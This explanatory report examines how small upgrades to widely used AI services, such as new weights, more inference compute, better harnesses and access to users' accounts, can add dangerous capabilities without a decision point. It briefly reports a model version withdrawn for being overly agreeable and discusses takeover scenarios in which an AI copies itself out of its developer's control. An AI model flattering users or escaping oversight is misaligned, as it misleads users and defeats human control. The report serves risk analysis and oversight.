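# How Incremental Upgrades to Widely Used AI Can Bring Dangerous Capabilities Unnoticed

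## The concern and where it comes from

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) use it through a service, such as a chatbot, translator or programming assistant, which a company runs on its computers and changes from time to time. The service relies on a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical settings called weights. In *training*, a computer works through huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. *Deployment* is the release of a model into use. An *agent* is a model that a developer has also given a goal, some tools (such as a web browser or a way to run programs) and permission to take many steps without asking.

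Developers usually keep changing an AI service after they deploy it. They may replace the weights, train the model further, connect it to new tools, widen its permissions or let it use more computing power on each task. An *incremental upgrade* is any such change that the developer presents as an improvement rather than a new product. The concern is that a long series of these upgrades can make a harmless service with millions of users dangerous, without anyone having decided to accept the danger.

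This report follows *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, in calling capabilities dangerous if they raise a system's potential for mass harm. These include a system's ability to develop weapons, hack, manipulate people, develop further AI and spread copies of itself. The harm may come from a malicious user, a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended, or a malfunction.

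### The argument in premises

The boiling-frog argument takes its name from the tale of a frog that sits still in slowly heated water until it dies. Applied to AI, its claim is that people will accept a danger that they reach by small steps, although they would refuse the same danger if it arrived at once. It has five premises:

1. People adopt an AI service widely while it is harmless.
2. The developer improves the service in steps.
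3. Whoever reviews a step judges it to be small.
4. No step forces anyone to decide whether to accept the danger.
5. Together, the steps produce a dangerous capability.

Premises 2 and 5 are about machines, premise 3 is about tests, and premises 1 and 4 are about people and their institutions, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Capabilities might well add up to something dangerous while the tests detect it in time, or the tests might miss it while some unrelated event forces a decision anyway. The argument also assumes, though no premise states it, that people would have refused the danger if it had come all at once. If they would have accepted it in exchange for the benefits, then the small steps made no difference.

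Premises 3 and 5 may look hard to reconcile, since it seems odd that small changes should add up to a large one that nobody measured. Simple arithmetic removes the oddity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, defines a gap $G$ between what AI systems can do and what the means of controlling them can handle. When a system changes from one assessed configuration to the next, the gap changes by

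$$\Delta G = \Delta C_{\text{AI}} - \Delta C_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose reviewers approve any upgrade for which $\Delta G$ stays below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. After $n$ upgrades, the gap may have widened by almost $n\varepsilon$, and the rule sets no limit on $n$. But control can also improve at each step, in which case the gap need not widen at all. According to the analysis itself, the equation is an identity and not evidence that capabilities are outpacing control. To find out whether they are, someone would have to measure both on comparable scales.

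Premise 4 is the one that AI companies have tried hardest to make false. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it will test for and what it will do when it finds them. It centres on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that the developer names in advance and at which it requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Google's May 2024 framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?*, is a model's ability to acquire resources by itself and use them to run additional copies of itself. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind explains that developers typically choose thresholds to be "decision relevant", meaning that each marks a level at which possessing or deploying the model safely takes additional protection. A threshold is thus meant to create a *decision point*, a moment when someone with authority must say yes or no.

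A safety framework can catch a dangerous capability only if someone runs the tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that tests and safeguards that suited one configuration of a system may need revision when the configuration changes. Developers do not repeat every test after every change, so a framework needs a *review trigger*, a rule for how large a change must be before the developer fully tests the model again. If an upgrade is too small to meet the trigger, no one decides whether it has crossed a capability threshold, wherever the thresholds are set.

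Some observers think that decision points have already become scarce. *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line*, a forum essay on agents with broad permissions and weak security, complains that talk of red lines assumes a single point at which to raise the alarm, while deployment is continuous and incremental. Another forum post, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, argues that the public could see and take stock of ChatGPT's release, whereas large gains now come month by month, between one model release and the next. Both posts offer impressions rather than measurements, but they state premise 4 about as clearly as anyone has.

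### What frogs do

Experiments like the one in the boiling-frog tale date from the 19th century. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs in water while searching for the seat of the soul. A frog without a brain stayed where it was, but an intact frog tried to escape once the water reached 25 °C. In 1872 Heinzmann heated the water from 21 °C to 37.5 °C over about 90 minutes and reported that a normal frog made no attempt to leave. In 1875 Carl Fratscher heated the water even more slowly, by about 0.002 °C per second, and two of his frogs stayed in it until they stopped breathing. When he enlarged the flame partway through another trial, the frog became agitated and tried to get out. William Sedgwick concluded in 1888 that the rate of heating explained the conflicting results, since Goltz had warmed his water roughly twenty times as fast as Heinzmann.

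Modern biologists reject the tale. The zoologist Victor Hutchison called it entirely incorrect in 2002. When experimenters warm the water by about 1 °C per minute, a frog becomes increasingly active and eventually jumps out if it can. This rate is much faster than Fratscher's, so the modern work does not exactly repeat the old. Contrary to the other half of the tale, a frog dropped into boiling water dies. Either way, how frogs behave is not evidence about companies, regulators or software. The name is only a convenient label, and the argument about AI needs its own evidence.

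### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early and detailed account of how advanced AI might arrive as a collection of steadily upgraded services. He intended it to be reassuring. Researchers on AI risk had mostly imagined a single general agent that pursues its own goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", which would be many products, each built for a task such as translating a text, steering a car, or designing an aircraft part. The range of tasks would widen until the services together could do whatever a general intelligence could do, including developing new services, but no single system would need all these abilities.

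Drexler described the life of such a product as a loop in which developers choose a task, design, train, test and deploy a system, collect feedback from its use and upgrade it, often with several stages under way at once. Wide deployment speeds up the loop because the developer can pool experience from every copy; a maker of self-driving cars, for instance, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. AI would also speed up AI research, but the improvement would come from a whole research process involving many tools and people, rather than from one machine altering itself. Drexler thought superhuman services could arrive without any technological discontinuity. He was partly describing how the industry already worked and partly advising it to continue that way.

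Drexler had several reasons for thinking this path safer. A system whose task has a definite end has no reason to seek power. A translator may need vast knowledge of the world, but its job ends once the text is translated, and plans for next year would not help it do that job. Because development is separate from use, a product can stay fixed while people test it thoroughly before release. Independent services can also check one another, with one proposing a plan and another criticising it. Once services can supply whatever people want from a general agent, there is less incentive to build one. If somebody builds one anyway, highly capable systems will already exist to contain it. Drexler still expected problems, but he thought researchers would meet them as routine faults, with years of experience behind them, and that humanity would not suddenly face a powerful machine unprepared.

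The report includes a chapter on what could still go wrong, such as services empowering people with bad intentions, helping someone build a dangerous agent, or pleasing users while harming them. Drexler also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. This matters for the boiling-frog argument because, without such a line, a developer can upgrade a safe service into an unsafe agent without noticing.

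Peter McCluskey was more hopeful on this point. In his review *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he expected specialists to be able to agree on which systems had narrow goals and which had broad ones. He suggested using this difference as a fire alarm. If developers found that they had to build systems with broad goals to compete, everyone would know that the risk was high, which would in effect create a decision point. Even so, McCluskey was only about 50% confident that AI services plus ordinary vigilance would be enough to avert a global catastrophe.

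The boiling-water analogy comes from a comment on the same review, by a reader who had watched one of Drexler's talks. The commenter compared the world to a body of water whose temperature is the level of AI capability. Drexler's AI services would warm all of the water evenly until it passed the boiling point. Water can exceed its boiling point without boiling if no first bubble forms, and in the comment the bubble stands for someone's attempt to dominate the world. On this reading of Drexler, nobody makes the attempt because everyone else has equally advanced services and would strike back.

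The commenter doubted that capabilities would keep rising evenly across states. The United States might secretly develop better chips, keep them to itself and gain services that no rival could match. Or every power might learn from the services that whoever moved first was certain to win, in which case equality would not protect anyone. These cases are hypothetical and concern deterrence between states. Unlike in the boiling-frog argument, everyone notices the rise in capability, and the peace the comment describes depends on their noticing. But the comment shares with that argument the idea that danger can lie in a general level of capability, raised by ordinary and useful products, rather than in any one machine that stands out.

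### Services that merge

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to the model. He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything, but his *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services) questioned whether the services would remain separate. He argued that a powerful service is hard to make safe individually, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. Many complex tasks do not split neatly into parts, and where different services need the same underlying abilities, it is more efficient to build those abilities once. Human supervision also becomes inefficient when a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. The firm then has little reason to keep the executive,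 and the narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an instruction as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler also regarded this last possibility as dangerous.

Events since 2019 have supported Ngo's point about shared abilities. Drexler's report came out just before developers settled on general-purpose models, which they train once, at great expense, on very broad material and then adapt cheaply to different uses. The same model may now underlie a translator, a tutor and a programming assistant. Drexler's loop of deployment, feedback and upgrade continues, if anything faster than before, but the boundaries between tasks, on which much of his case for safety depended, have largely gone. A developer can test a translator on translation but has no complete list of tasks on which to test a general-purpose model, and an upgrade meant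 to improve the model's programming may also improve its hacking. A flaw in the shared model can spread to everything built on it. However, few companies can afford to train the leading models, so regulators have fewer places to watch.

Expectations about automating AI research have changed considerably. In a *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that automating every part of AI research might be possible in theory but would be nobody's first choice of project. Drexler's own text treats nearly complete automation as the natural result of advancing AI. Amazon's safety framework, in a passage that *Unmitigated?* reproduces, now lists the full automation of AI research among the capabilities that could lead to severe harm.

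### Neighbouring concerns

Two better-known worries about AI resemble this one. The first is sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls it the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The boiling-frog argument is about how a capability arrives and leaves open how the harm happens. For example, a service could gain the ability to help design a weapon through twenty modest upgrades, and somebody could then use that ability in an afternoon. The two worries can also apply to the same scenario, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 story of reassuring progress that ends in disaster. The argument doesn't depend on whether *takeoff*, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, is gradual or sudden.

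The second worry is a slow loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk category, and describes it as unintentional and caused by many systems, with no single defining event. Kasirzadeh uses the phrase "boiling frog scenario" for a different concern, which can cause confusion. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that social harms such as disinformation, mass surveillance and economic disruption build up and weaken institutions until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse.

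*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in part because they need human work to function. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. This could happen without anything going wrong in any single AI system, and without any system having an ability that a safety framework would list as dangerous. The paper therefore holds that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough. The boiling-frog argument, by contrast, is about a capability that a particular service has on a particular date, which a good test of that service could in principle find.

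## How a service already in use becomes more capable

A service's abilities at any given time depend on more than its model's weights. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can appear, unpredicted and undetected, after a model's release as well as during its development. The paper, which proposes regulation for the most capable models, lists five techniques for getting new abilities out of a released model. A developer or customer can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on material chosen for a task. A user can tell it to reason step by step. Someone can also give it tools such as a search engine, use another model to search for better prompts, or build it into a larger program. Services now also gain abilities in other ways, notably through extra computation and access to users' accounts.

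### New weights and further training

The model behind a product name such as ChatGPT can change while the name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when the company retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, conversations that had used them automatically continued on newer ones. Programmers who build on OpenAI's models can request "chat-latest", a label for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries between May and August 2026 announcing a new or updated model behind that label, but none gives any measure of what the new model can do.

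The developer decides on these replacements, sometimes after showing a major model to a government. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had a short preview period to review security concerns before GPT-5.6 came out in July.

A company can also train a model further without changing its name. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more accurately, and in May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read. Outsiders learn what the company chooses to describe, which is often a change in style. Two updates from 2025 had effects that would not be expected from their purpose. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was overly agreeable. An update to o4-mini was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI withdrew it within a week because automated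 monitoring found more flagged content.

In both cases the company noticed and reversed the change. But these were faults of behaviour, which show up in ordinary conversations. A new ability to find flaws in software might not show up until somebody asked for it. Developers also often let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, and the customer then decides what the model gets better at.

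### A common unit for upgrades

A five-point gain on a mathematics test and a five-point gain on a medical test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by converting gains into training computation. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation $C$, and some later enhancement raises its score. Let $C'$ be the computation that the developer would have needed to reach the higher score by training alone. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

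$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for the score as five times the training computation.

One estimate compares the gain from a better training method with the gain from more computation. In some mathematics systems, a second model, the verifier, picks the best of many candidate solutions. Training the verifier on human ratings of each reasoning step, instead of on the final answer alone, raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the training computation had raised it by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the step-by-step ratings were equivalent to using $200^{8/20}$, or about 8, times the computation.

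Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than running their own experiments, to study five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompts, agent software, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and many were above 20. The largest figure in their main table, over 3,900, was for training a model on human examples and preferences to follow instructions. But the model was scored on the same preferences it had been trained to satisfy, and it did not improve at all on many other language tests. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%. Some enhancements did not raise the cost of running the model, while others raised it a hundredfold or more.

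The researchers had little confidence in any single estimate. Inventors tend to publish the tests on which their methods do well, and some comparisons were between models that also differed in other ways. A very high figure can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no unaided model can do at all. Still, the researchers thought the estimates were informative as a group, and the 2023 models did gain a great deal from cheap additions.

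Their data on AlphaCode, a programming model, show how such additions accumulate. Its developers made six successive changes to a version with about a billion weights, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the changes lowered the score slightly, and the most useful one added 3.8 points. Someone who reviewed the changes one at a time would not have seen a dramatic improvement from any of them.

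### More computation per answer

A developer can make a service more capable by letting the same model work longer. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, which "uses the same underlying model as o3" but thinks for longer. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to o3's in every category tested. For safety details, OpenAI referred readers to o3's existing *system card*, a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests.

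The developer sets the default amount of thinking, and paying users can often choose more. These settings can change by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two thinking levels for GPT-5.2 and unintentionally shortened a third, which it restored on February 4. The mistake made the service weaker, but for more than three weeks the service ran with a setting that affects capability and that the company had not chosen.

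Training models to reason at length before they answer accounts for a large part of AI progress since 2023. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this training improved early reasoning models' results on three tests of science and mathematics about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

More recent work measures the effect of increasing a model's budget without changing the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger budgets of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The models could also summarise their earlier work to keep going, and submit an answer more than once.

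| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
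| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the runs, nothing indicated to the model which submission was correct.

On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their full ability was not measured. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate each new model's ability by more than the last one's, and a customer who spends more than the testers did may have a more capable service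 than the one they measured.

### Tools and the software around the model

The *harness* of an agent is the software that passes tasks to the model, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. Developers improve it continually. In February 2026, OpenAI gave programmers a hosted shell, in which a model can run commands, and automatic summaries of earlier work, which let it carry on with long tasks. In July, OpenAI added a way to coordinate several agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a similar change in October, when GPT-6 Pro kept its name but gained several agents that can work on parts of a task at the same time. Outsiders can read about such features but often cannot separate their effect from the model's. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on a computer finished 1.9 times as fast, but that figure combines the effects of a new model and an updated harness.

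Researchers disagree about how much the harness adds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a small set of software repairs on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found scores ranging from 23.2% to 38.8% for the older GPT-4o but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Replacing the model had a larger effect. Within one harness, switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

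There are good reasons to discount the biggest differences between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a harness that scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to a test with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one, so a low score can reflect a poor connection rather than a poor harness. On the paper's own set of tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. The paper also cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses and by 16.8 points across twelve models.

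The choice of harness has a clearer effect on cost than on quality. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, likewise found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time. A saving of this size can raise capability on tasks where extra computation helps, because the same money buys more attempts.

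These studies compare one working harness with another, so they do not measure how much a chatbot gains when it first receives tools. That gain is surely larger, because a model that can only write text cannot repair a program and run it. It is also not settled whether better models gain more or less from a harness. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) summarises an experiment by Starace in which the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points and, on the harder tasks, the most capable model gained the most. Hu and colleagues found that better models gained less on repairing known software faults and more on open-ended programming. If better models do gain more on open-ended work, each new model also makes the service's existing tools more powerful.

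### Discoveries by users and learning during use

Some improvements need no action from the developer. Users discovered that models solve more problems when told to think step by step. Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on many tests, this technique improves performance as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. Anyone who reads about such a method can use it the same day on an unchanged model. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. A developer can look for new methods in its usage records, while outsiders depend on users to publish them. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound.

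A service may also learn from its users. In *online learning*, which Anderljung and colleagues mention as a possibility, new data keep changing the model's weights. Memory is a more modest form of learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the service stores information that the model reads later. According to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026), a background process now builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations, even if the user doesn't ask it to remember anything.

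The developer designs the memory, but its contents depend on each user's history, so a tester who starts with an empty account is not testing quite the same service that someone has after a year of use. Most of what a memory holds is probably harmless detail about the user's work and tastes. Tests of new accounts cannot show whether accumulated notes could also make an agent better at something dangerous.

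### Access to accounts: OpenAI's dots

What an AI agent can do depends on what it can access as well as how well it reasons. ChatGPT has gained access to more tools and data in many steps. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* describes two of these steps. Operator, released in January 2025, could browse the web, fill in forms and place orders. Its successor that July could also draw on a user's email and work on websites where the user had logged in. Between the two releases, businesses gained the option to link ChatGPT to their calendars and cloud storage, as BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Lot More Personal, But Not For Everyone* reported. In 2026, American subscribers to the Pro plan could connect ChatGPT to their bank and brokerage accounts in a preview, according to the news site iAfrica. By October, OpenAI was extending that feature to free users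 in the United States.

On September 29, 2026 the company introduced *dots*, agents that keep working between conversations. A dot has its own computer in the cloud and originally ran on GPT-6 Astra. The user gives it a goal, connects apps and defines what it may do without asking. Another feature launched the same day lets an event in a connected app, such as a new message, start a task in ChatGPT. At first dots were available only on higher-priced plans, and individual subscribers in most of Europe could not use them.

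By November 19, dots could interact with over 4,000 apps, control the user's own computer and run on a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, including those in Europe. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* put the number of available plugins, or connections to other services, at more than 10,000, though this figure may not count the same thing as the November one. Dots could now sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, and American subscribers on the $20 plan could let them make purchases.

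The models improved during these months too. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had expanded the family of models behind dots and made them faster and more reliable. It said that dots had also become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. But a password manager or a means of payment adds to what a dot can do even if its model stays the same. A weak agent with access to a payment account can waste its owner's money in a way that a much more capable agent limited to drafting orders cannot.

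Responsibility for this access is divided. OpenAI decides which kinds of connection to offer, other companies supply many of the apps, and each user decides which accounts to connect. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes a new activity view where users can see what their dot is doing and stop it. This helps users oversee their own dots, but a regulator or researcher who wanted to know how many dots can spend money or send email would need figures from OpenAI.

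### Capacity to run agents

The combined effect of agents also depends on how many can run and for how long. Epoch AI estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insights* entry that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The estimate combines data on chip sales with an index of how well hardware runs models. It covers only supply, not how many agents are running or what they are doing. A developer can use the extra capacity to offer agents to more subscribers or to let each agent work longer, without a new model.

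## Why steady improvement can bring an abrupt change in danger

The upgrades described so far raise measurable quantities, such as a test score or how long an agent can work. For safety, the important question usually has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a system can break into a company's network and steal its data. The answer depends on the measured quantities, but it can stay no through years of steady improvement and then change to yes after a few ordinary upgrades.

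### Long tasks

Suppose that an attack takes $n$ steps, that a system succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and that a single failure ruins the attack. If success at one step does not affect success at another, the chance of completing the attack is

$$P = p^n.$$

When $n$ is large, small improvements in $p$ make a great difference:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Task length with an even chance of success |
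|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

From the first row to the last, success at each step rises by less than three percentage points, which would be hard to see on a chart. The last column is the number of steps $n$ at which $p^n = 1/2$, or $n \approx 0.69/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the system has an even chance of finishing.

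An attacker who can try again does not need a reliable system. With 50 independent attempts at the 100-step attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is under 4% when $p$ is 93%, but 91% when $p$ is 97%. The change is still steep, and it comes at a lower level of ability than with a single attempt.

Real tasks fit the formula only roughly. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and failures are not independent of one another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives each task to a model six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every run, all six runs would have agreed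 on only about 3% of tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. A standard fit to METR's data implied that repeated runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs, but the actual figure was 83%. Many failures therefore seem to come from a particular obstacle that the model cannot get past, rather than from bad luck. If so, trying again helps an attacker less than it would if failures were random. But a new model that can get past the obstacle may succeed every time at a task that earlier models always failed.

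### Contests

Other dangers depend on doing better than an opponent, as when a hacker has to outwit the people who defend a network. Chess players predict the results of contests with the Elo system, which gives every player a rating. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

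In the Elo rating system, a player expects to score 50% against an equal and 91% against an opponent rated 400 points lower. A small rating gain raises the expected score most when the players are evenly matched. Gaining 50 points takes a player from 50% to 57% against an equal opponent, but only from 10% to 13% against a much stronger one. A system whose rating rises at a constant rate will therefore seem to make little progress while it is far behind, and will gain faster as it draws level. But the expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so it need not change if defenders get the same upgrades as attackers.

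### Abilities that are dangerous only together

Many attacks need several abilities and become practical only when a system gains the last one. Suppose an attack needs three abilities, and a system manages two of them 95% of the time but the third only 5% of the time. The chance that it manages all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.5%. If an upgrade lifts the weakest ability to 90%, the chance rises to about 81%. Testers who look only at the ability that improved may find nothing alarming, because it may be harmless by itself.

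The missing piece can be something added to the model rather than one of the model's own abilities. In the discussion under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post about whether AI will change abruptly, one commenter imagines, without predicting it, giving an existing language model a loop that keeps it running, a long-term memory, and a monitor that resets it when it goes wrong. The model would be no more intelligent the next day, but it could pursue goals without stopping. OpenAI's dots, which keep working between conversations, already have something like such a loop.

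The same arithmetic can also help safety. The attack fails as long as the system lacks one necessary ability, however good its other abilities are, so a developer who knows which ability is missing can watch for it or withhold it.

### The argument that danger can arrive suddenly

A 2026 essay on an online forum used similar ideas to answer critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book's story, an AI called Sable becomes able to copy itself out of its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research, and combines these abilities to take over the world. Critics objected that AI has improved gradually, so such abilities were unlikely to arrive with little warning. The essay argued that this confuses intelligence, which may well rise gradually, with the ability to outwit humanity. Even a system that gained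 only one IQ point a day would go from outwitting people sometimes to outwitting them reliably in a fairly short period.

The essay's best example comes from programming. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers, and by November Claude Opus 4.5 was transforming their work, although it was only the latest in a series of improved models. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can do, and in January 2026 it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 (METR 2026). That is a doubling about every 16 weeks, close to the pace of the previous few years. So programmers' experience seems to have changed sharply while task length kept growing at close to its usual pace. However, the evidence for the sharp change is mostly programmers' own reports, and developers were also improving the software around the models.

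The essay took its other examples from Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic. In one of them, engines improved for two centuries after the invention of the steam engine around 1700, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. But cars, lorries and tractors with internal combustion engines replaced those horses, not steam engines, and the timing depended on prices and roads as well as on what engines could do. The decline also took twenty years, which is a long time for anyone watching to notice it.

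The chess example has an arithmetic problem. According to Jones, chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. Under the Elo formula, a computer with an expected score of 10% is about 382 points behind its opponent. Ten years of progress would add 500 points, putting it 118 points ahead with an expected score of about 66%. Reaching 90% would require a gain of 763 points, or about 15 years at that pace. The starting figure is also doubtful, since IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion in a match in 1997.

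The curve does steepen in the middle, as the essay's argument requires. But on these numbers the computer's expected score rises from 10% to 32% after five years, 66% after ten and 89% after fifteen, so people would have had plenty of time to see it coming. How sudden a change is depends on both the shape of the curve and how fast the underlying ability rises. Jones did report a faster change at Anthropic, where 80% of new employees' questions disappeared within six months of language models starting to answer some of them, but this is one person's experience of one kind of work.

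The essay also considers whether dangerous abilities will arrive at different times, so that researchers can study each one before the set is complete. It argues that they would plausibly arrive close together, since all of them depend on general intelligence, and that a delay might not help much anyway. Developers are probably not testing for every dangerous ability, and a system that is good at AI research could make up for its own weaknesses. If one ability arrives late, the others will have become stronger in the meantime. It is also unclear what anyone would do on learning that AI systems had become, say, superhumanly persuasive. The claim that the abilities will arrive together is weaker than these doubts about a delay, because METR has found that models can do much longer tasks in some fields than in others.

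### MacAskill's objection

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a review of the book in which the philosopher Will MacAskill argued the other side. He wrote that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely", and he saw no good argument for expecting them rather than step-by-step improvement. He also criticised the book for skipping from current models to strong superintelligence. In his view the period in between is crucial, because people could use AI systems to help make the next ones safe and would learn what the first superintelligent systems were going to be like. But he thought that AI able to automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or years, though not within the days or seconds that Yudkowsky had once considered.

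MacAskill and the essay disagree less than they seem to. He was writing about leaps in intelligence, and the essay is about what a given level of intelligence makes possible, so both could be right. But they differ over how much warning to expect. If progress is gradual, someone who keeps testing for a dangerous ability might see the AI succeed 5% of the time, then 20%, then 50%. The danger would come as a surprise only if testers were looking at the wrong ability or tested so rarely that the whole change happened between two tests.

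### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers made an earlier version of this argument about language models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which appear suddenly once a model's size or training computation passes a certain point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models do no better than guessing until they reach that scale, and then do far better. The examples included multi-step reasoning and some programming tasks.

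In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness often came from the scoring. A test that accepts only an exact answer gives no credit for getting closer. By the formula for long tasks, if a model's accuracy on each part of a five-part answer rises from 50% to 90%, its share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 59%. Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous measures, such as the probability that a model gave to the right words. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

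Later researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training, using three measures, two of them continuous. All three began to improve only when the model's *pre-training loss*, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output changed abruptly at the same point.

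In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition and other tasks from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, so two training runs with the same design can produce models with quite different abilities. If the same is true of the large models behind popular services, a developer who retrains a model cannot assume the new version has the same abilities as the one it tested.

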